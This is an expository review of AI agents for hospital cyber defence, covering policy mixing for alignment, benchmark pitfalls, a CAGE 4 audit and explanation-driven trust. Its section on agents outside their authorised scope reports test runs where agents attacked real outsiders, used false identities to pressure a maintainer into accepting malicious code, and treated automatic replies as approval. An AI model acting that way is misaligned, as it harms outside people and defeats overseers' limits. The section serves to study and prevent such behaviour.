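### Priorities as weights

Norms and policy checks give yes-or-no answers, but many choices in an incident are matters of degree. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, express priorities as a weight. They take an agent that has already learned to defend a network and mix its policy with a second one, the alignment policy, which favours actions that protect whatever the operator cares about:

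$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{learned}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$, and the operator sets $\alpha$ to a value from 0 to 1. If the learned policy gives "restore the database" a probability of 0.2 and the alignment policy gives it 0.9, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ the agent restores the database with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

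The same arithmetic shows that mixing in an alignment policy can make an action less likely without ruling it out. Suppose the alignment policy gives isolating the database a probability of 0 because nurses need it, while the learned policy gives it 0.6. With equal weights, the mixture still gives it 0.3. Over ten independent decisions, the agent has a 97 per cent chance of isolating the database at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

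To build the alignment policy, Mujtaba and colleagues score each action by how much it protects confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard goals of information security. They measure the distance $d$ between an action's scores and the best attainable ones, then give the action a probability proportional to $e^{-d}$. Every action therefore has a nonzero probability, even at $\alpha = 1$.

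They tested the method in a modified version of CAGE 2 with three extra kinds of server, which handled data, the website and logins. The original reward ignored these servers, so an agent trained on it alone had no reason to defend them. The alignment score is the share of steps in which the agent chose an action that served the chosen goal. For confidentiality, against an attacker who wandered through the network looking for these servers, the scores were:

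| Method | 16 hosts | 31 hosts | 46 hosts | 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Mixture, α = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive mixture | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Reward shaping, smaller bonus | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Reward shaping, larger bonus | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The usual alternative is reward shaping, which gives the agent a bonus during training for each action that serves the goal. It worked better on the smallest network, where it reached 0.90 with the larger bonus and lost 723 points on the original task, while the half-and-half mixture reached 0.53 and lost 991. By 61 hosts, its performance had collapsed. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare or too diluted for the agent to learn from among so many possible actions, but they didn't establish the cause, and longer training might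 help.

The mixture's steady scores are less impressive than they look, because they measure agreement with the alignment policy, which makes every decision at $\alpha = 1$. A high score also does not guarantee less damage to the servers. With integrity as the goal and 61 hosts, the agent at $\alpha = 1$ scored a perfect 1.00, but the measure of overall damage to the critical servers was 0.61, the same as for an agent with no alignment. That measure gives most of its weight to confidentiality, and the attacker could still reach the servers that the integrity goal left out.

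Following the alignment policy also seriously hurt performance in other settings. On the smallest network with confidentiality as the goal, the agent at $\alpha = 1$ lost 3,648 points on its original task, while a passive agent that only watched lost 3,199. With availability as the goal, even the half-and-half mixture did worse than the passive agent on all three larger networks.

The adaptive version is meant to avoid this drawback. It sets $\alpha$ to 1 while an attacker is damaging one of the critical servers and to 0 the rest of the time. On the smallest network, its overall alignment score was only slightly higher than with a constant $\alpha$ of 0.5, at about 0.52 compared with about 0.51. It reduced damage more, at least against an attacker who went straight for the servers that hold confidential data, where the damage measure fell from 0.28 to 0.17. But it changes priorities one step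 late, after the damage has begun, so some of the hospital's records would already be gone.

Mujtaba and colleagues describe confidentiality, integrity and availability as stand-ins for broader human objectives. In a hospital, the gap between these measures and patient safety is wide. Their scores give credit for restoring a compromised server, even though restoring it interrupts the service for a step. An agent could therefore raise its score while cutting nurses off from allergy records, because the formula has no term for patient safety. The builder could add one, but would need a way to predict how each action affects patients.

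Someone also has to control $\alpha$. Mujtaba and colleagues see an advantage in letting operators change it during an incident without retraining. But an operator who can lower the priority of patient privacy during an incident is ranking the hospital's values. The hospital could fix a permitted range for $\alpha$ in advance and use the weight only to choose among actions that its norms already allow.

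### Principles that a model learns to apply

A language model can also learn its priorities from principles written in ordinary prose. In constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and reinforcement learning uses those comparisons as its reward. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, trains a model on worked examples that reason from the text of a safety policy. A second model, which is given the policy, then grades further answers until the first model recalls and applies the policy without having it in its prompt.

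The argument for this approach is that no list of norms covers every case. Suppose records are leaving and the printed list is three hours old, so norm 1 requires isolation. But a patient with a severe penicillin allergy arrived an hour ago and isn't on the list. A model that reads the admissions log and has learned to put patients' safety first could detect the omission and delay isolation. Staff could write a norm about new admissions, but it wouldn't cover a transfer from another ward or a broken printer.

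Defenders of fixed rules can reply that staff can test a norm on a hundred invented incidents before the agent is deployed and know that it will give the same answers afterwards. Staff can't do this with a model's judgement, which may change with the wording of a log entry that an intruder may have written. A model might also state a principle correctly whenever asked and still fail to act on it halfway through a long task.

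### Agents outside their authorised scope

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a routine test in which agents tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

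AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also switched off the filters that normally block harmful security work. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but included no rules for using the internet. Errors in the set-up also led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. These errors don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions.

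Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, built a fully simulated test for AISI, so that no real person was at risk. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The filters were off, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

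Based on OpenAI's own tests, however, its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* rates Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct, because Souly and colleagues designed their scenarios to bring out scope violations, using hard tasks on which earlier attempts had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

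AISI then looked more closely at the worst case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the agent submitted its code. They edited its summary of the work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it whether the attack would be acceptable. When asked, it usually answered after about four edits that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

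Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For three of the six, the gap between answers and actions was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though this may be partly because it recognised more often that it was in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training details needed to test this. Whatever the cause, a model's answers in an interview are poor evidence of what it will do during an incident.

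### What could have prevented it

Souly and colleagues made the instructions clearer by adding one line to the prompt, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", and reran the ten scenarios that had produced the most trouble. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. MulVAL similarly denies any permission that isn't listed, but it applies this rule every time, while the model broke its instruction in 8 per cent of runs.

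A check on tool calls could have turned that line into a real limit. It would have needed a short list of sites from which agents could download tools, and a way to tell requests that fetch something from requests that create an account, post a message or change somebody's files. The site and the type of request can both be determined from the request itself, so the check wouldn't have needed to know whether the maintainer was a real person, which Mythos 5 kept getting wrong. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other tests and is now extending them to this kind of test. It concludes in its report that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

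A normative supervisor could have enforced the same limit only if it got its facts from a source other than the model. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI persona because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding tools, but a human developer could equally have added that file. A supervisor that accepted the model's claim that the maintainer was part of the exercise would have validly concluded that the attack was permitted. Weighted priorities would at best have made the attacks rarer. The priorities used by Mujtaba and colleagues cover only the defender's own servers and include no term for harm to outsiders.

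Asking for permission, as norm 3 requires, can also fail. In the ten troublesome scenarios, Astra asked for approval of a particular action in 82 per cent of runs. Nobody was there to answer, and the test software always sent the same automatic message telling Astra to continue and use its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. The hospital needs another constitutive norm stating that only a reply that comes from the duty manager's own account and names the action and the machine counts as approval. The policy check has to verify the reply rather than rely on the agent's interpretation, because an agent under pressure to finish its task may interpret almost any message as approval.

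## Testing rules, learning and combinations against each other

Staff can send the agent fake replies to check that it accepts only the duty manager's approval. Testing whether written knowledge makes the agent better at detecting and responding to attacks is harder, because improvement is a matter of degree. Suppose the hospital has three ways to spot stolen staff accounts: a set of rules, a learned profile of each user, and the two combined. It has to compare them fairly to choose one.

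### Designing a fair comparison

Each candidate needs the same information. If the rules use the staff roster and the profile doesn't, a win for the rules may show only that rosters are useful. The builder can find the source of a gain by changing one thing at a time:

| Comparison | What a difference measures |
|---|---|
| Profile with the roster as an input, against profile without it | The value of the information |
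| Profile with a rule about the roster, against profile with the roster as an input | The value of writing it as a rule |
| Rules and profile together, against rules alone | The value of learning |
| A rule built into training, against the same rule as a check on alarms | The value of closer integration |

The information an agent receives in a test must also be available in real use. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports that a workshop of 25 specialists warned against "magic" observations, which a simulator can supply but no real monitoring tool could, such as a list of every compromised machine.

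The candidates should also have the same daily alarm limit, set at the number staff can investigate, because a detector allowed 200 alarms a day will find more attacks than one allowed 20. Computing time usually matters little in use. Wolk and colleagues measured 0.006 milliseconds per decision for a simple rule in CAGE 2 and 28 milliseconds for their slowest learned defender, and both are fast enough for a hospital.

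Labour matters more, because in the 40 hours a specialist might spend writing rules, the hospital could label 1,200 past sessions at two minutes each. A fair test would give those labels to the learned candidate. It would also count a year's upkeep for both candidates, including repairing the rules after software updates and relabelling data and retraining for the learned one.

To run the attacks, the hospital could hire testers who haven't read the rules or seen the training data. AMIDES, the detector for variants of known malicious commands, lacked this safeguard because its designers also wrote the evasions used to test it. The builder should also leave at least one kind of attack out of development, so that the test measures how each candidate handles a new kind of attack.

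A learned component starts from random weights, and some starting weights lead to better results than others. Hicks and colleagues consider several independent training runs essential for a statistically valid result. Bates and colleagues trained each of their defenders 25 times, but many comparisons use only one run. Testing one trained defender on more events makes its score more precise but doesn't show how well another training run would do.

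### Training on the future

Researchers often ignore the order of events when they set aside a random part of their data for testing. The training data then include events that happened after some of the test events, but a real detector can't learn from events that haven't happened yet.

Suppose half the attacks in the last three months of a year use tools that didn't exist before then. A classifier catches 95 per cent of attacks made with tools it saw in training and 30 per cent of the rest. If the year's data is split at random, every tool appears in the training data, and the measured detection rate is 95 per cent. Training on the first nine months and testing on the last three gives (95 + 30) / 2 = 62.5 per cent, which is the rate the hospital would have experienced in those three months.

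Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) called this temporal bias in *TESSERACT*. They argued that published results for classifiers of malicious Android apps, with F1 scores as high as 0.99, were commonly inflated. They tested three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years, requiring the training data to predate the test data.

They also described spatial bias, which comes from testing on an unrealistic share of malicious items. Too large a share inflates precision and therefore the F1 score.

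Retraining on recent data may not be enough to keep up with changing attacks. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

Leaks can occur even when the time order is correct. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) identifies ten pitfalls that can make a security system look better than it is, and finds that they are widespread in published research. They include unsuitable baselines, the base-rate fallacy and data snooping, which is the use during development of information that wouldn't be available before deployment.

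Choosing the best of several versions on the test data is a form of data snooping. Suppose a builder tries ten equally good versions, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The best score will, on average, be about 3 points too high (1.54 standard deviations). The builder can avoid this by choosing a version on data from one period and testing it on unused data from a later one.

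These are older studies, but recent work finds the same faults. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, identifies random splits as a recurring weakness. These systems produce long series in which neighbouring records look alike. If a detector reads a one-hour window that moves forward a minute at a time, consecutive windows share 59 of their 60 minutes. With a random 80/20 split, about 96 per cent of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data (1 − 0.2²). The review cites experiments in which such leakage substantially raised F1 scores and AUCs.

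The same review points out that a split by time can still leak information from the test period into training. A window may straddle the boundary, or a program may rescale all the data using averages that include the test period. The hospital could leave a gap of at least one window between the two periods and calculate every average from the earlier period.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that most security benchmarks have no usable time axis, and a single snapshot can't show drift however a researcher splits it.

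*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes similar problems in detectors that trace how programs, files and connections affected one another. Some researchers used the final test data to choose alarm thresholds or to decide which saved version of a model to use. In 2025, Bilot and colleagues rebuilt eight such detectors in one framework and gave them a common test, and the resulting rankings differed from the published ones.

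### An audit of CAGE 4

Reinforcement learning has further pitfalls, because the simulator produces both the training data and the score. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) examined the simulator used in many comparisons of network defenders. They reran KEEP, which chooses its actions with a graph neural network, and H-MARL Expert, which uses a hand-written rule to choose between learned sub-policies. Researchers use these two defenders as baselines because their code and trained weights are public, not because they won. KEEP came fifth in the original competition, and none of the four teams above it released its code or weights.

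| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −193.68 | −129.53 |
| Reproduced score, averaged over four runs | −191.34 | −131.34 |
| Score on the same 100 episodes | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Restore commands per episode | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Score without the check for busy agents | −286.90 | −282.41 |

Both published scores replicated. On the same 100 episodes, H-MARL Expert scored 50.89 points higher than KEEP, but 40.3 of those points come from a penalty for restoring machines. The simulator deducts one point for every restore command, a penalty missing from the reward tables in its documentation, and KEEP issues about 40 more of these commands per episode. The lead is therefore weaker evidence for adding an expert rule to a learned defender than the scores suggest.

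The remaining 10.6 points are less than the largest gap Rice and colleagues saw between two runs of the same KEEP policy, which was 14.9 points. H-MARL's lead still matters, because restoring a machine interrupts service, and a defender that achieves the same protection with half the restores is better for a ward. But the split doesn't show why H-MARL restores less often. The reason may be the expert rule or one of the many other differences between the two systems.

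#### Commands to busy agents

A restore takes five steps in CAGE 4. If a defender gives an agent another command during that time, the simulator discards it without an error message, but still deducts a point if it was a restore. The documented observation doesn't include whether an agent is busy, so a builder could easily miss the problem.

KEEP and H-MARL both contain a check that makes them wait. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, the simulator carried out the same actions as before, but the score fell by 145.98 points. KEEP's score fell by 99.58 points without its check. Without the checks, the two defenders would be 4.49 points apart, so most of the gap between their scores comes from a few lines of code that have little to do with how either one defends a network.

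Rice and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that takes over from KEEP whenever it finds an infected machine and orders a restore. They tested one version that sent commands whether or not an agent was busy, and another that held them until the agent was free.

| | KEEP alone | Rule added, commands sent at once | Rule added, commands held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore commands from the rule, per episode | 0 | 401.8 | 74.3 |
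| Restores that hit an infected machine | 45.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Score | −187.32 | −520.29 | −192.84 |
| Extra restore charges compared with KEEP | 0 | 364.4 | 36.9 |

When commands were sent immediately, the rule trailed KEEP by 332.97 points and did better in only one of 100 episodes. When commands were held, it trailed by 5.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 21.3 behind to 10.1 ahead, so the test could not show which was better. The actions carried out were identical in both versions, and the whole difference between the versions came from points deducted for commands that never ran.

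#### Precision depends on the definition

The 65.2 per cent figure counts a restore as correct if an intruder was on the machine just before the restore finished. KEEP scores 45.6 per cent by that standard. It scores 71.6 per cent for the same actions if a restore counts as correct whenever an earlier alert had named the machine. Another paper reports a recovery precision of 61 per cent for KEEP but doesn't define a correct recovery.

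Rice and colleagues made a timing mistake of their own. They first compared each restore with the state of the network after the step had run. Every successful restore had removed the intruder by then, so it counted as wrong, and KEEP's measured precision was a fraction of a per cent.

### How much a score varies

KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and the competition's evaluation program doesn't fix the random numbers it uses. In Rice and colleagues' tests, these choices and their consequences accounted for 88.9 per cent of the variation between episodes. An average over 100 episodes had a standard error of about 6.3 points, so repeated averages would usually fall within about 12 points of the long-run value. That margin is larger than the 4.65 points between first and second place in the competition.

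A defender's score also depends on how it turns its probabilities into actions. KEEP's score falls from −187.32 to −552.22 if it always takes its most probable action instead of choosing at random.

Scores also differed widely between training runs. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's training program and trained the defender from scratch with three random starts. The final scores were −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, a spread of 126.7 points, which is more than twice H-MARL's lead over KEEP. Two of the three runs were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may come from the defender learning more slowly in some runs.

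The stopping point can reverse a result. In another experiment, the researchers trained KEEP with and without its check for busy agents, starting from the same weights each time. After 100 rounds of training, the version without the check was ahead in all four pairs, by 1,213 points on average, but from 200 rounds onwards it was behind in all four. A team with limited computing power could have stopped at 100 rounds and drawn the wrong conclusion.

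Scores also depend on the attacker. When Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, KEEP's score fell to −1,115.65 and H-MARL's to −842.76, about six times their usual losses. Poor adaptation doesn't explain the whole drop, because the new attacker does more harm to any defender.

### Five things to disclose

Rice and colleagues ask researchers to publish five things with every score:

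1. Which trained weights and which version of the code they used, and whether they retrained the defender.
2. How the defender chose its actions, which random seeds and how many episodes they used, and what the stated spread measures.
3. What they scored, by what rule and in which scenario. For a precision, this includes what counts as correct.
4. Which attacker the defender faced.
5. Whether counts of actions mean commands given or actions carried out, along with the number of restores of each kind.

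None of the five published comparisons they examined stated everything in the first four items. One compared a system with seven defenders to scores from the standard scenario, which has five. For the hospital, the last item is the easiest to overlook. A supplier's claim that its agent "isolated 400 machines" could mean that the agent issued 400 commands, most of which did nothing.

### What the audit says about rules and learning

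The audit doesn't show that hand-written rules choose restores better than a learned policy. The added rule used the simulator's true state, including which machines were infected, while KEEP used only alerts. KEEP also made 35 per cent of the restores in that test, so the rule wasn't acting alone.

The near-tie between KEEP and the rule with perfect information is partly a result of the one-point penalty that the simulator's designers chose for each restore, so it doesn't show that learning matches such a rule. Before restore penalties, the rule was 31.4 points ahead of KEEP, but it lost 36.9 points more to those penalties. If every action stayed the same, the rule would lead with a penalty below about 0.85 points per restore (31.4 / 36.9), and a higher penalty would favour KEEP. A hospital would set very different penalties for restoring a ward's workstation and restoring the portal.

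Another pair of tests gives a rough idea of how much the information helped. Against the attacker that concentrates on disruption, a similar rule with access to the true state improved KEEP's score by 241 points. A version that relied on stored alerts improved it by only 35, which is within the 89-point gap between identical runs. At any given step, only 28 per cent of the machines its alerts had flagged were infected. Both versions sent commands to busy agents, so neither figure cleanly measures how good the rule was, but most of the benefit seems to have come from access to the true state.

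Wolk and colleagues' older tests on CAGE 2 are a fairer comparison of rules and learning, because both used the simulator's ordinary observations. A simple rule that only restores machines scored −823.89, and the best learned defender scored −57.14. When the researchers changed the network, the rule stayed within a few percentage points of its original score, unlike most of the learned defenders, but the worst learned score on any changed network was still much better, at −255.6. The rule was crude, though, and a specialist given as much time as the learned defenders' designers had might have written a much better one.

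Singh and colleagues' original experiment is still more direct evidence for H-MARL's expert rule than H-MARL's lead over KEEP, because their single learned policy used the same improved observation. But KEEP's training runs were uneven, so the 50-point gain that Singh and colleagues reported may partly reflect luck in training. Averaging over 100 test episodes doesn't remove that luck, so the comparison needs several training runs of each version.

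### The comparisons side by side

The comparisons involving the web-server rule and the list of memory functions come closest to isolating the effect of written knowledge, because the learned part stayed largely the same. In most of the others, several things changed at once. The results below leave out the labour of writing rules, labelling data and building simulators. CAGE scores are better the closer they are to zero.

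| Task | What was tested | Baseline | Baseline result → tested result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect attacks in recorded traffic | Random forest | Suricata's rules | 61 → 1 of 105 attacks | Small recording, unlike the training data |
| Catch altered malicious commands | AMIDES alongside Sigma rules | Sigma rules alone | 0 → 358 of 512 evasions | The designers wrote the evasions |
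| Detect cross-site scripting | Logic Tensor Network with a web-server rule | Same neural network without it | Precision 0.088 → 0.213 | No comparison with a simple filter on alarms |
| Detect malicious logins | KnowGraph | Euler | AUC 0.897 → 0.911 | Nearly all alarms would be false at realistic attack rates |
| Find flaws in Java projects | IRIS with GPT-4 | CodeQL alone | 27 → 55 of 120 flaws | Most alarms still counted as false |
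| Find flaws in Java projects | Codex, a general agent | IRIS with the same model | 33 → 60 of 105 flaws | The flaws were public, so the model may have seen them |
| Find memory flaws | Claude Code with a list of memory functions | Claude Code without it | 40 → 48 of 50 flaws | The list was complete and correct |
| Change a network to hinder an attacker | COHORT's team of agents | One agent with the same model | 10.7% → 46.7% of changes worked | The attacker followed a fixed script |
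| Defend CAGE 2 | Best of six learned defenders | Rule that only restores machines | −823.9 → −57.1 | Crude rule; the learned defender fell to −172.3 after two servers swapped roles |
| Train a CAGE 2 defender | Simple reward for safety | Detailed penalties | 1.41 → 1.29 machines compromised | More disruption of the critical server |
| Defend CAGE 4 | H-MARL Expert | Single learned policy | −179.8 → −129.5 | Luck in training could account for part of the gain |
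| Defend CAGE 4 | KEEP with an added rule, commands held | KEEP alone | −187.3 → −192.8 | The rule could see which machines were infected |

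## Explanations, trust and how much the agent may do alone

Comparisons like these can help the hospital choose an agent. Staff then have to decide whether to accept each of its recommendations and which actions it may take without asking them. A clear explanation can make both decisions seem easier than they are.

### A valid derivation from a wrong fact

An explanation lets a person follow how the agent reached a conclusion. Reliability is how often the agent's conclusions are correct, and the evidence for it is the agent's record on many cases with known answers. A guarantee is a proof that something holds in every case a model covers, for example that the shield limits how long the agent can keep the ward cut off from the database.

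An agent can have any of these without the others. A neural network that classified 980 of the last 1,000 alarms correctly is reliable even if nobody can follow its reasoning. The shield protects the ward's access even when the agent makes poor decisions, and the agent can clearly explain a conclusion that is false.

Suppose the hospital's scanner last ran on Sunday, and staff installed the missing patch on the portal on Monday. On Tuesday the agent warns that an intruder could reach the patient records. Part of its proof trace looks like this:

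```
controls(portal)                        [takeover]
  runs(portal, bookingService)          [fact, Sunday's scan]
  remoteFlaw(portal, bookingService)    [fact, Sunday's scan]
  canReach(portal)                      [direct access]
```

Every step follows from the ones below it, so an analyst who checks the reasoning will find no mistake. The trace differs from Sunday's, which was correct, only in the day it was printed. If the analyst trusts the trace and blocks the portal, patients lose access to their test results because of a flaw that no longer exists.

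The trace at least lists the facts it depends on, and anyone can look up the portal's software version in a minute. But it doesn't show which facts are missing. When Sommestad and Sandström tested MulVAL, it wrongly ruled out 34 machines that the attackers took over. MulVAL had no trace for any of them, because a program can only print traces for conclusions it has derived.

### Where the trace stops

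A trace that includes a learned component explains only the reasoning after that component. Here the agent recommends locking a nurse's account:

```
lock(nurse7)                [locking rule]
  largeDownload(nurse7)     [fact: 4,100 records in an hour]
  stolenAccount(nurse7)     [learned component: score 0.93]
```

An analyst can see why a stolen account and a large download lead to a lock, but not why the neural network gave the account a score of 0.93. If the network had learned a reasoning shortcut and swapped the meanings of "stolen" and "large download", the trace would have the same form.

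A method such as SHAP might show that an unusual login time raised the score most, but this only describes how the network scored the login, and the nurse may have swapped shifts. A language model can also write a fluent explanation, but the text may not describe what determined the model's answer.

Scaraggi and colleagues draw on earlier work that separates interpretability, how easily a person can understand a model's behaviour, from explainability, the ability to justify its outputs. In that account, explanation methods can provide explainability, but interpretability requires neurosymbolic AI. The nurse's case shows a limit to this claim, because the agent that recommended the lock is neurosymbolic, yet a person can interpret its rule but not its score.

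The hospital can partly make up for this by showing the component's record beside the score. If 200 past sessions scored above 0.9 and 16 of them involved stolen accounts, the trace should include "8 per cent of such sessions involved stolen accounts". Otherwise, many readers will think a score of 0.93 means near certainty.

### What analysts want from an explanation

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). Survey respondents confirmed that their tools had high rates of false alarms, which people had to check by hand. Interviewees attributed most of these alarms to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected the behaviour it was meant to detect, but the behaviour had a legitimate reason.

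The hospital's nightly backup harmlessly triggers the rule that the database should never open a connection. Knowing that a backup was due would help the analyst, but that fact has to come from explicit knowledge about the site. An explanation that only repeats the rule is useless, because the analyst already accepts that the database opened a connection.

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, published in 2023, Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in a range of roles. Most wanted learned tools to work alongside rules, not replace them. They found the output of learned tools hard to reason about, but they didn't always find rules easier to interpret, which makes sense when a rule has a dozen exceptions and the person who wrote it has left. They valued explanations for checking a model and understanding an event, but thought existing explanation methods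 didn't give analysts everything they need for the work that follows.

These small interview studies are good evidence about why analysts are dissatisfied, but they don't show how common each view is or whether explanations lead to better decisions. A larger study from 2025, *Too Much to Trust?* by Rastogi and colleagues, combined a survey of 248 people with 24 interviews. Participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. If analysts behave the same way at work, a good explanation could keep them from noticing that a detector is inaccurate.

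### Better decisions or just more agreement

Experiments outside security suggest that this worry is justified. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews or answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was correct. The effect may be weaker among security analysts, who know their field better than these participants knew their tasks, but that would need to be tested.

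Having a person approve every action is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 experimental results, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. This was more likely when the AI alone outperformed the person. It was also more likely in decision tasks, which would include judging an alarm, than in creative work.

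To find out whether its staff trust the agent to the right degree, the hospital needs to measure how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Suppose the agent advises staff either to dismiss or to investigate each of 100 alarms, and its advice is correct for 80. Because there are only two options, staff make the right decision on the other 20 whenever they reject the agent's advice.

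| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 60 of 80 (75%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct decisions | 74 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Decisions improved overall, so a test that measured only accuracy would count the explanations as a success. But staff now catch only 6 of the agent's 20 mistakes, where they used to catch 14. With $a$ for the agent's accuracy, $c$ for the share of correct advice that staff follow and $w$ for the share of wrong advice that they follow, the share of correct decisions is

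$$a\,c + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If the agent's accuracy is $a$, the explanations change the share of decisions staff get right by $0.20a - 0.40(1-a)$, so they help only when $a$ is above two-thirds. If concept drift or a clever intruder reduces the agent's accuracy to 50 per cent, staff will get 62.5 per cent of decisions right with explanations and 72.5 per cent without them, at least until they notice and become more sceptical.

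Even at 80 per cent accuracy, whether explanations help depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Without explanations, staff reject 20 pieces of correct advice and follow 6 pieces of wrong advice. With explanations, they reject 4 correct pieces and follow 14 wrong ones. If following wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting correct advice, explanations make things worse.

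The hospital can run this test on recorded alarms with known answers, under normal time pressure, and show explanations to a randomly chosen half of the staff. The test should include many cases of wrong advice, because with only 20, a measured rate of 70 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 46 to 88 per cent.

Asking staff whether they like the explanations is no substitute. *To Trust or to Think*, also from 2021, by Buçinca and colleagues, tested ways of making people think before accepting advice, such as having them give their own answer first. In the experiment, which had 199 participants and didn't involve security, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

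### The NCSC's "inconvenient truth"

In September 2026, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. As Martin (2026) summarises the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an attacker's program gets a clear signal of success because a break-in either works or doesn't. Defence often has no such signal. A defender also acts on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

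Chismon advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. Under the NCSC's framework, the risk of automating an action depends on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* adds that the lowest-risk tasks often involve advising a person instead of changing a system directly. Chismon also wants research into how to prove deterministically that "low-risk" actions really are low-risk.

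One objection is that he makes attackers sound freer than they are. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that an attacker whose agent scans the wrong target or exposes its operator may go to prison. Krell thinks organisations can remove much of the friction in defence by approving classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance. His suggestion is compatible with the NCSC's advice, but under either approach the hospital still has to work out which actions qualify.

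Waiting for a person is also risky, and will become more so if automated attacks become more common. Martin reported in September that attacks had not yet risen to match the record rate of software patches. By November, the security company Infrawatch had counted 10,848 services running autonomous attack frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some may belong to legitimate testers, since the frameworks began as testing tools. The NCSC responded that agentic defence will eventually be the best answer but needs time to mature. Until then, the NCSC advises organisations to put basic security first, including keeping an accurate list of their machines.

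The NCSC is building defensive agents for a national project called Cyber Shield. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that the agency wants reliable, explainable AI that system owners can authorise to make significant changes in real time.

Few organisations seem to have got that far. In *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, Palmer (2026) reports a survey by the cybersecurity company Flashpoint in which 25 per cent of teams were using agentic AI and 20 per cent were piloting it. Another 35 per cent were considering it for the next 12 to 24 months, and 20 per cent had no plans to use it. The teams' agents mostly retrieved information and ranked alerts, though some also blocked internet addresses.

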